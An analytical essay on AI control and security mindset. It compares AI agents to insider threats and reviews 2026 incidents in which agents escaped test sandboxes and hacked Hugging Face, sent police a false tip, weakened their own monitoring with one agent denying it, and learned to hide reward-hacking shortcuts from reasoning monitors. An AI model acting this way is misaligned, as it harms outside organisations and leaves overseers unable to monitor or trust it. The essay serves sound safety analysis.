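Bunn wanted to settle the question with data from exercises run by people independent of the guards. The inspectors' findings about Y-12, published the same year, suggest that this independence is essential.

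Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. In the simulation, a site needs ten guards and has eight. Its managers take about six months to notice the gap in security, then hire more guards to close it. If hiring has no side effects, security recovers. But if managers can properly supervise only ten guards, a larger force lets in more infiltrators. Security improves at first, then gets worse, and the managers respond by hiring even more guards.

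Ghaffarzadegan concludes that the simulation supports two of the three mechanisms, common-cause failure and shirking. This slightly overstates the support for Sagan, because shirking alone wasted guards without making the site less secure, and did real harm only when combined with infiltration. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire either, although it led managers to take on risky projects until there was little margin left. In the economic model in *Redundancy and Reliability*, however, shirking alone can make a system with more backups less reliable.

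All of these results depend on invented numbers. For example, Ghaffarzadegan assumes that guards become 30% less effective once a site has 20% more of them than it needs. The simulation is more useful for the remedy it suggests, which is to increase supervision as the number of guards grows. When the simulated managers did that, hiring more guards worked. By the same reasoning, an AI company that doubles its checkers should also put more effort into checking them.

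### An AI as an insider

Organisations treat outsiders and insiders differently, and *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* uses the difference to explain why AI agents are hard to secure. A social network uses automatic limits to stop users from reading strangers' private messages. Its engineers need much broader access, so the company has colleagues review their code and approve sensitive commands. This is practical because it has far fewer engineers than users. AI agents that do engineering work would need an engineer's access, and there could be far more of them than people to review their work.

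Several readers of the essay doubted that agents need so much access. One guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit with 20% of the access. Another pointed out that a person would quit a job that required repeating one step a thousand times and asking permission each time, whereas an AI can work that way indefinitely. If they are right, a company could restrict its agents' access much more tightly than its engineers'. Others expected companies to grant broad access anyway, because it is cheaper and easier.

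Agents may also be copies of one another. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is disloyal, independently of the rest. A team of 200 then has an 18% chance of including at least one disloyal member, but the chance that two given members are both disloyal is one in a million. Now suppose that 200 copies of one model do the work, and that the model has a one in 1,000 chance of being misaligned. The chance of having any misaligned worker falls to 0.1%, but in that case all 200 are misaligned. The chance that two approvers are both misaligned is also one in 1,000, so requiring a second approver gives no extra protection against misalignment. Real copies can behave differently if they have different instructions or have read different things, but safeguards should not depend on that.

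It is also harder to dismiss a copy of a model than a human employee. One of the essay's readers observed that a company that fires one careless developer out of 100 loses about 1% of its developers, while anything it does about one copy of a model affects every copy. Withdrawing the model could stop most of the company's work, which gives managers a strong reason to explain away an alarm. The boss at Y-12 was upset about losing even one specialist for a couple of weeks.

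An AI agent's speed makes this worse, because the agent could finish a harmful job before anyone has read the first alarm. Another reader noted that requiring a second person's approval protects a company partly by slowing people down, since it is hard to do major damage slowly.

In other respects a company has far more power over an AI than over an employee. It can record everything the agent reads, writes and runs. A bank can't monitor a manager this way, because he goes home at night, where kidnappers may reach him. An agent has no family to threaten and no debts, and it can't meet a foreign spy away from work. An outsider can influence it only through something it reads, and the company can keep a copy. The record may still be too long for people to read, and it shows what the agent did but not necessarily why.

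A company can also put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail each time, to see what makes it misbehave. What it learns about one copy usually applies to the others, since they share their training. Gandhi's officials couldn't test what Beant Singh would do if he were alone with her and another conspirator. But repetition helps much less with a model that can recognise tests.

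### Where the comparison fails

The figures from human cases do not apply to AI. Most of the insiders in Hoffman and colleagues' study wanted money, and most of the saboteurs in Moore's study had suffered some setback at work. These motives help employers decide whom to watch and when. A misaligned model has no salary or career, and its aims probably formed in training, before it did any work for the company. The 97% figure is therefore no reason to expect a warning from an AI.

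Human institutions also depend on most of their people being loyal. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that no organisation can operate without some trust in individuals at every level. Dividing duties and requiring a second signature work because the second person is probably honest. If copies of one untrusted AI write the code, review it and investigate the alarms, there may be no honest majority to rely on, and a company cannot create one by adding copies.

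A human insider can learn the safeguards and adapt to them. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia from within the FBI, worked in counterintelligence and searched the bureau's own database for his name to see whether he was under suspicion. An AI agent that helps write monitoring software would be in a similar position. Unlike the FBI, a company using AI agents can keep that work away from the model it is monitoring and start each job with a copy that remembers nothing of the last one. It gives up that advantage if it lets agents keep notes from one job to the next, or trains new models on documents that describe its safeguards.

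The cases are most informative about the people on guard, who will be much the same at an AI company as anywhere else. The officers at Y-12 stopped responding to alarms because most were false and checking them was tedious. They would probably have done the same if the alarms had come from software monitoring an AI.

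## How AI companies applied their own safeguards in 2026

On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's research network. Staff traced it to AI agents taking a hacking test, and saw that the agents were leaving messages for one another when they should have been working separately. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. Two weeks after the alarm, agents taking the same test broke into another company's computers.

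OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed failures involving their own models in 2026, and these disclosures are some of the best public evidence of how AI companies use safeguards in practice. In some cases the company had switched a safeguard off. In others it had never extended the safeguard to the work involved, or it noticed the problem weeks or months late.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI gave it to several models, including an internal research model it never meant to release. The agents ran on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but from 8 July some of them got out through previously unknown software flaws. They were looking for answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they broke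 into parts of its systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 700 agents in the attack and about 1,200 on the message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. It had started investigating because of an alarm on 19 July about agents' activity on its own network. That activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but without it OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

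### What was off, and why

In its first account of the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the safeguards it uses for released models were "intentionally not enabled" during the test. The company wanted to measure the most its models could do, and the filters that normally block hacking would have hidden some of their ability. Someone has to test models with the filters off, because a company that underestimates a model may release it with too little protection.

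However, that reason doesn't explain why OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors didn't cover the test. These AI monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and a monitor that only reads and reports doesn't make a model worse at hacking. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and most use of its internal coding agents, but not this test. The technical report adds that the company had concentrated its monitoring on coding rather than research. As a result, it wasn't monitoring agents that it had told to break into computers.

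OpenAI had also left out the standing instructions and surrounding software that it gives to released models. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding them reduced the models' likelihood of attacking computers outside the test by more than 99%. This omission may be easier to justify, because some of those instructions might also have made the models less willing to hack inside the test.

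The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a similar test later in July and kept its security monitoring on. It too had disabled the filters, and had deliberately given the agents internet access. It named the networks they could attack but didn't specify how they could use the rest of the internet, and some of them took unauthorised actions. OpenAI (2026) reports that two of the 19 incidents involved its GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during the Institute's testing.

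The Institute started the test on 25 July. On 28 July its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Three days is a long time for an AI agent, but the case shows that testers can measure a model's full ability and still watch what it does.

### Three warnings

OpenAI had signs of trouble before the alarm on 27 June. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Another alarm followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out a shared service. Security staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling that response didn't understand what the agents' messages meant,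 although other people in the company had already seen them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as both missing warnings and failing to act on them. More monitoring helps catch warnings but doesn't necessarily ensure that anyone acts on them. OpenAI later ran its current monitors on records of the incident and found they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company had been using findings from its investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so a new kind might be harder to catch.

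An extra day's warning would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, staff had two weeks' warning and had correctly traced the activity to the test, but the test continued. OpenAI reports their advice but not their reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff were tired of false alarms, like the officers at Y-12, or saw no danger in agents passing notes.

OpenAI has since begun to require chain-of-thought monitoring for any model that can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, during both reinforcement learning and testing. It has tightened isolation and restrictions on internet access, and is writing clearer rules on who must respond to an alarm and who can stop a run. For the most severe alarms, it expects responders to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

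The 30-minute rule reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. In effect, it applies Saltzer and Schroeder's deny-by-default principle to alarms. Pausing work can be disruptive. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The new measures did not end the problem. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September and paused training again.

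### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Each time, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. Claude mostly mistook the real computers for part of the exercise.

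The models had been through safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. Like OpenAI, Anthropic wanted to measure what the underlying model could do. It says that leaving out the safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained. Containment here depended on the claim that the machines had no route to the internet. Coral, Yudkowsky's fictional security expert, wants this kind of neutral statement in a safety story, and someone could have checked it before the first run. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of internet access, or monitoring during the tests, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

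Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had inspected a random 2% of the runs, it would have had only an 11% chance of picking any of the six. A 95% chance would have required inspecting about 39%. Anthropic instead searched every run, starting on 23 July, and had identified all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. Knowing what to look for must have helped, but most of the delay was because nobody had looked earlier.

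SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic overlooked a separate batch of records in this search and came across it in August while gathering material for METR. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system.

Anthropic considers the first three incidents closer to a failure of the test set-up than a failure of alignment. That is a fair description of a model that attacks a real computer while believing it is simulated. It fits Claude Opus 4.7 less well, because in all four of its runs the model recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it wasn't. The newest of the three, a research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, but Axios' *Anthropic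 paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented witness statement about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes from *Investigating unintended model actions*, which Anthropic published on 9 October. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions permits whatever it omits, a weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder identified.

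Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The tip had gone to spam and no detective followed it up, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police also said that such cases involve real victims and grieving families, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

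The Australian government also learned of an incident late. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

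The table shows how long the organisation running the AI took to discover each of five other incidents.

| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | January | August | About seven months |
| Earliest of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July | April | 24 July | About three months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
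| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Models go out of bounds in the UK test | 25 July or later | 28 July | 3 days at most |

The two quickest discoveries began with an alarm from live security monitoring. Anthropic made the three slowest by reviewing old records. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that even imperfect monitoring during the work matters a great deal.

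### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI reported that its AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one of them had then denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which, according to OpenAI, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the agents were doing internal coding work and that OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe.

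OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for why the agents did this. It suggested that they might have been too persistent in a "benign" way, treating the monitoring as one more obstacle to finishing the job. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, also describes the cause as unknown. The false denial doesn't settle the question, because the agent could have been trying to conceal what it did or could have described its work wrongly for some more ordinary reason.

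The cause matters for training because an overeager agent may only need clearer limits, while an agent that was trying to avoid being watched would be evidence of something much worse. Whatever the cause, the agents were able to change the monitoring of their own work. A control scheme should prevent this by narrowing agents' access, and it should not rely on an agent's own report of what it did.

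These cases are less dramatic than the attack on Hugging Face, but they may be better evidence about everyday practice. The agents were doing the kind of work that AI companies most want to hand over to them, and nobody had asked them to hack anything.

### Google's misplaced penalty

A developer can also damage its safeguards by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts to earn its reward, and mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Shah and colleagues had warned that training against a behaviour can teach a model to hide it.

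According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its answers became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

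If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% increase reflects their true number, it took 126 at the end.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

By the end, the model was taking more shortcuts, and the number it did not mention in its reasoning had roughly quadrupled. A checker that read only the reasoning would have counted fewer shortcuts than before and concluded that the model was improving.

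Google also looked at a comparable run in which it had hidden the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of training as at the start, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The affected run was small and not part of any model that Google released, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google uses the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

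Google's mistake is worrying because OpenAI's main remedy after July was to monitor more chains of thought, which can currently be very revealing. Gioino reports that Sam Manning of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, said the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI did find attempts to tamper with the record, but the models wrote about them openly in their reasoning, and none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. A mistake like Google's could remove that openness even if the monitors were all running and the logs were accurate. A company that relies on chains of thought therefore also needs to know how it trained the model that wrote them.

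### Was better security enough?

Alan Chan, also of GovAI, said at a briefing in Washington on 29 September that models inside AI companies had not necessarily had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought that running models with hacking safeguards off was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", though he didn't name one. He also suspected that the tests companies publish before releasing a model don't represent how the companies have actually used it.

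OpenAI and Anthropic had already conceded much of this in their disclosures. Both stress that the models ran under special conditions. OpenAI says that its production safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it tested, and Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. This means that both companies had effective tools and did not use them where they were needed. The distinction between testing and release may reassure customers, but it is less comforting for anyone worried about misaligned AI inside a company, where the newest and least understood models run.

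Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will keep looking for holes (Sabin 2026, *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*). She was surprised by how intensely the agents thought about the system that would score them, even after they had found answers.

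OpenAI's findings about the agents' training support Cotra's view. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When a task seemed impossible, agents kept trying and turned to increasingly risky methods. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded agents in training for going outside the bounds of a task, and that the agents did so more often as training went on. A stronger sandbox would not have removed those habits. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task seems broken.

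OpenAI's sandbox failed in the July incident, but staff had evidence of this weeks before the break-in and could have stopped the tests, so the incident doesn't show that control was hopeless. Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI's capabilities. This gap may well become the main difficulty, but in most of these cases the companies could have detected the problem earlier with methods they already had.

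The disclosures cannot show how common such failures are. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. Even a long report can be selective. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything about the incident. The companies that said their own production safeguards would have worked did so after they knew what had happened.

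Hacking tests are also poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because the testers remove the filters that would stop an attack and tell the agents to carry one out. This objection applies less to the false police tip and the weakened monitoring.

Some incidents may remain undiscovered. Anthropic's July disclosure involved three organisations, and the two it had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

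## The case that control fails without security mindset, premise by premise

In most of the 2026 incidents, the company either wasn't using a safeguard it had that would have helped, or had seen a warning and carried on. These may be mistakes that companies will make less often with experience. A more pessimistic explanation is that no company can rely on control without security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail and removing the assumptions its safety depends on. The argument for this view has four premises.

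1. A control scheme is only as safe as the assumptions behind it.
2. A capable misaligned AI puts pressure on the weakest of those assumptions.
3. People find such weaknesses in advance only if they look for them and have the authority to act on what they find.
4. Companies under competitive pressure often lack people like that, or overrule them.

If all four premises are true, many AI companies are running control schemes with weaknesses that nobody there has found or fixed, and a capable misaligned AI would probably find some of them. In that case, those companies shouldn't count on control to prevent serious harm.

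Even if this conclusion is right, a particular scheme could still succeed, because the AI may be well-meaning or the company may be lucky. A company full of security experts could still be unsafe. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that a new control scheme has serious weaknesses, which seems likely given how often attackers have found holes in ordinary software.

### Assumptions and the pressure on them

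The first premise is close to a truism, although security specialists feel it more strongly than most people. In MIRI's first dialogue, Coral finds it disturbing to need an assumption at all, however good the safeguards around it. The risk grows with each assumption. If a scheme needs $k$ independent assumptions and each is true with probability $p$, they are all true with probability $p^k$. With six assumptions at 95% each, that is about 74%. To be 99% sure that all six are true, the company would have to be about 99.8% sure of each one.

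Real schemes often hold up even when an assumption is false, because one safeguard may cover for another and a false assumption does no harm until something exploits it. Anthropic's mistaken belief that its test machines had no route to the internet led to break-ins in only six of the 141,006 runs it first searched. The premise is therefore best read as a limit on confidence, in that a company can't be surer of its scheme than of any assumption the scheme can't work without.

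The second premise applies to any agent whose goal is blocked by the safeguards, even if it hates no one, because it will benefit from any gap it finds. The agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted only the answers to a test. But the word "weakest" is an overstatement, because the agent has to find the gap first, and its search may be detected.

Suppose that each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds with probability $s$, and that the company detects a failed attempt with probability $d$ and stops the agent for good. The agent's chance of succeeding before the company stops it is

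$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,d}$$

If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the results are as follows.

| Failed attempts the company detects | Chance that the agent eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2% | 34% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 2% |

Even mediocre monitoring makes a big difference here if somebody acts on it. A more capable agent would choose its attempts better, though. If one in ten succeeded, its overall chance of success would be 85% with 2% detection and 36% with 20%. Such an agent might also be harder to detect. So the premise becomes more plausible as systems improve, and it may be false for a clumsy system.

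### The adviser and the merchant drones

Yudkowsky argues for the last two premises mainly in a second dialogue between Coral and Amber, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). Amber has invested in a company that raised $100 million to build drones that will buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. The project's head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a working prototype and a small pilot market. When Amber worried that someone might trick the drones into handing out money, he replied that of course nobody would program them to give money to just anyone. Coral concludes that he can imagine the drones only working as intended, and that he lacks even ordinary paranoia.

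Amber suggests that the investors could press Mr Topaz to appoint a "Special Advisor on Robustness". Coral thinks this would be useless. To build a secure operating system, Coral would want three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder. An adviser brought in by investors has limited influence and would have to win an argument over every unpopular decision, such as leaving a service switched off by default. If there were 20 such decisions and the adviser had a 90% chance of winning each, the chance of winning them all would be about 12%, and an attacker may need only one that the adviser lost.

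Mr Topaz may also be unable to choose a good adviser. Coral borrows the investor Paul Graham's observation that bosses without good taste in design can't tell which designers have it. Similarly, an executive without security mindset may hire someone who sounds serious and shows slides of the thousands of common passwords the system will reject.

The dialogue is fiction, and Coral wins the argument because Yudkowsky wrote both parts. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize a more recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for relying on parables and analogies instead of evidence. They are defending their own company's work, but their criticism also applies to the dialogue.

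Readers of the dialogue described real cases with mixed results. One said that a large maker of medical equipment appointed a developer with no special background as head of security. The developer went to training courses and hacker conferences, and after some years could judge consultants' work and hire real specialists. If that account is right, an organisation can acquire a skill that it lacked at the start. The same reader knew of another big company where the security staff got tired of having no influence and left.

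The 2026 incidents support the part of the premise about authority more strongly than the part about skill. Once Anthropic decided to look, it identified three break-ins in only a day, which suggests the search didn't take rare talent. At OpenAI, staff traced an alarm to the right test two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody stopped the test.

A company can also pay outsiders to look for security holes. Another of Yudkowsky's readers asked why Coral doesn't simply suggest a $10 million reward for each one. A reward gets real attackers to work on the system and requires no insight from the person paying. A third reader answered that companies already refuse to pay for flaws that seem unimportant to whoever is in charge. Mr Topaz would probably do the same. Outsiders can therefore make up for staff who don't look for weaknesses, but they can't help if managers ignore what they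 find.

### What an improvement is worth

Amber pleads that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would still help a great many people. Coral replies that improvements multiply the odds of success and don't add percentage points. The odds against Mr Topaz might be 1,000,000 to 1. If Coral is very polite and he accepts a few tips, his odds might improve fivefold, to 200,000 to 1 against, which is still 0.0% when rounded to one decimal place.

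Coral contrasts this with a project that has a 15% chance of success, where it makes sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%. To see the difference, let $p$ be the starting chance and $k$ the factor by which some improvement multiplies the odds. The new chance is

$$p' = \frac{kp}{1-p+kp}$$

The same fivefold improvement then has very different effects.

| Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|
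| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1% | 5% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 98% |

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the million-to-one odds, which are invented. AI companies have security teams, monitors that read what agents write, and staff who can halt a test. They are well ahead of Mr Topaz, though nobody can say whether their starting chance of success is nearer to 1% or to 50%. If it is in the middle of the range, a few good safeguards could raise it a great deal, and the dialogue becomes an argument for modest improvements.

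In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a developer that is incompetent at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it, but has ten employees who are very worried about misalignment. Coral would presumably call their position hopeless. Shlegeris thinks they could reduce the risk substantially if they stuck to measures that are cheap, need little computing power and don't get in colleagues' way. The disagreement is partly about the goal, since Coral wants the whole system to be secure, whereas the ten employees could be useful just by getting one monitor running where there was none.

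### Competition and the cost of care

Coral tells Amber that making the drones secure would add at least two years to the project or 50% to its length, whichever is less. A two-year project would take at least three years, and a ten-year project at least twelve. Amber hopes that careful work might be faster because it is cleaner. Coral makes the strong counterargument that if everyone has the same tools, anyone who finds a fast way to work carefully can work even faster by leaving out the care.

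AI companies may not have that much time to spare. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage estimated in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. Running a control scheme may take much less time than building a secure system from nothing, so a few months might be enough for some safeguards. But a careful company could still lose to a careless one, even if most companies are careful. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that in a race between developers who care about safety to different degrees, the first to finish is likely to be one that cared less.

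Economists and political scientists have often argued that races make people cut corners. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could divert time and money from safety research and encourage programmers to loosen restraints. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism, but it also cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk of disaster is low and don't race if it is high. So in theory, competition need not override caution when everyone can see the danger. The model also suggests that slowing down is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their systems can do.

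Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants in a game where each repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it also raised that player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

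The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, and that players' general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction, and players often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum risk was 90%. The researchers then noticed that players were more likely to act unsafely if their opponent had just done so. In one version of their analysis, based on 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high in that case. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

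These patterns fit the fourth premise, but they come from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their planned tests failed. Every pair played under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without a race. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a misaligned AI might hurt everyone.

The record of real companies is also mixed. Despite competition, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic paused some tests. Both did so after the harm had become public. Companies will sometimes stop, then, but the premise is about whether they listen beforehand. The experiment and the models make it plausible that many don't, though they don't establish how many.

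### Is AI safety like computer security?

Yudkowsky believes AI safety and computer security call for much the same mindset, because in both fields a clever opponent or system may find flaws the designers never imagined. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of AI catastrophe at around 5%, disagrees in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He thinks machine learning is a strange field of its own and that intuitions from other fields will mislead us about it.

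Pope compares machine learning with cryptography and rocketry. Swapping two nearby layers of a language model does little harm, but swapping two steps of a cryptographic procedure usually ruins it. For instance, a salt is nearly useless if the computer adds it after hashing the password. Researchers can add one model's skills to another by arithmetic on their weights, or join parts of different models without retraining. Doubling the size of a model usually works fine, while doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tank can make the rocket explode.

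Pope also argues that training has no adversary. A computer defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn to use the other 1%. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because no attacker is working out how to defeat it. Pope likens using security mindset here to using it in raising children.

This is a reasonable criticism of people who treat every step of alignment as a battle. But Pope's examples show only that models tolerate changes that nobody selected for their bad effects. Training is a selection process, and as Coral argued in the first dialogue, a search can find a flaw without any adversary.

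More importantly for control, Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary. If Pope is right that good values are fairly easy to instil, companies will need control less often, but that doesn't change the argument about what happens when they do need it. A control scheme is also largely ordinary software, such as servers, keys and logs. Schneier (2023), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, expects attackers to get into most machine-learning systems through insecure software, however interesting the mathematical attacks may be.

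A related objection is that present systems don't scheme consistently. Most of the events that Google DeepMind's monitor flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness, and OpenAI's agents wrote openly about tampering with records. Perhaps ordinary paranoia and a decent monitor are enough for systems like these.

Current controls may well catch much of the trouble for now. But overeager agents have already found holes that nobody else had noticed, so companies have reason to look for holes whether or not any system is scheming. A company that relies on its agents being clumsy also needs to know when they stop being clumsy, and tests might not reveal this if a system recognises them. The good record of earlier systems would offer little reassurance if the first system to scheme well could do permanent harm.

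### Why banks can live with fraud

The first reader to reply to Yudkowsky's second dialogue had worked for a consultancy that helped companies prevent fraud. The reader had seen fairly dysfunctional fraud prevention even at famous, successful firms, and asked whether that was really a mistake. Fraud losses are a tiny share of banks' costs each year, the reader argued, and banks reimburse their customers. Fraud would have to grow a hundredfold to ruin the banks, so they take some precautions and skip the elaborate ones that security experts would like. If the experts were right, the reader wrote, the financial system would be about to collapse.

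Coral had already conceded most of this. Coral says that if a program can't destroy anything important, it is usually better to fix its faults as they appear, and asks whether the drones might qualify. Amber answers no when Coral asks whether they carry only a small part of the company's cash each day, whether the company could repay every customer if it lost everything in transit, and whether someone compares paper receipts with the electronic records daily, so that the company would notice a problem before it was too late.

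An AI company could apply much the same test to each task it gives an agent. Repairing a program that nobody has used yet may pass, but a task that gives the agent access to the newest model's weights does not, and a company cannot compensate people killed in a disaster.

Banks also know roughly how much fraud costs them because it happens all the time, but there are no such figures for a catastrophe that has never happened. A bank can make up one year's losses with the next year's profits. Permanent harm can't be made up, and a 1% annual chance of it becomes a 26% chance over 30 years. The fraud comparison is thus a good reason to relax about much of an agent's daily work, but not about its most dangerous permissions.

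Another reader sided with the security experts for a different reason. Finding many small holes in a system suggests you don't understand it very well, and some of the holes may grow unexpectedly. That also applies to banks, but they have decades of data on the size that frauds tend to reach.

### What partial safeguards catch

Imperfect safeguards stop many attacks. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026) examined 70 security breaches and judged that three basic rules could have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65% of them. The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face also used a familiar sequence of steps, only faster. If most attacks rely on well-known weaknesses, a company can greatly improve its security without anyone who has Coral's deeper skill.

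The 65% is a judgement made with hindsight about attackers who never faced the rules, and some of them would have found another way in. Still, this objection holds up better than the others when harm is irreversible, as long as the safeguard works before the harm is done. Closing seven of ten routes to the model weights makes theft less likely. The other three are still worth closing, because an AI that has time to try them all may gain almost as much from three open routes as from ten.

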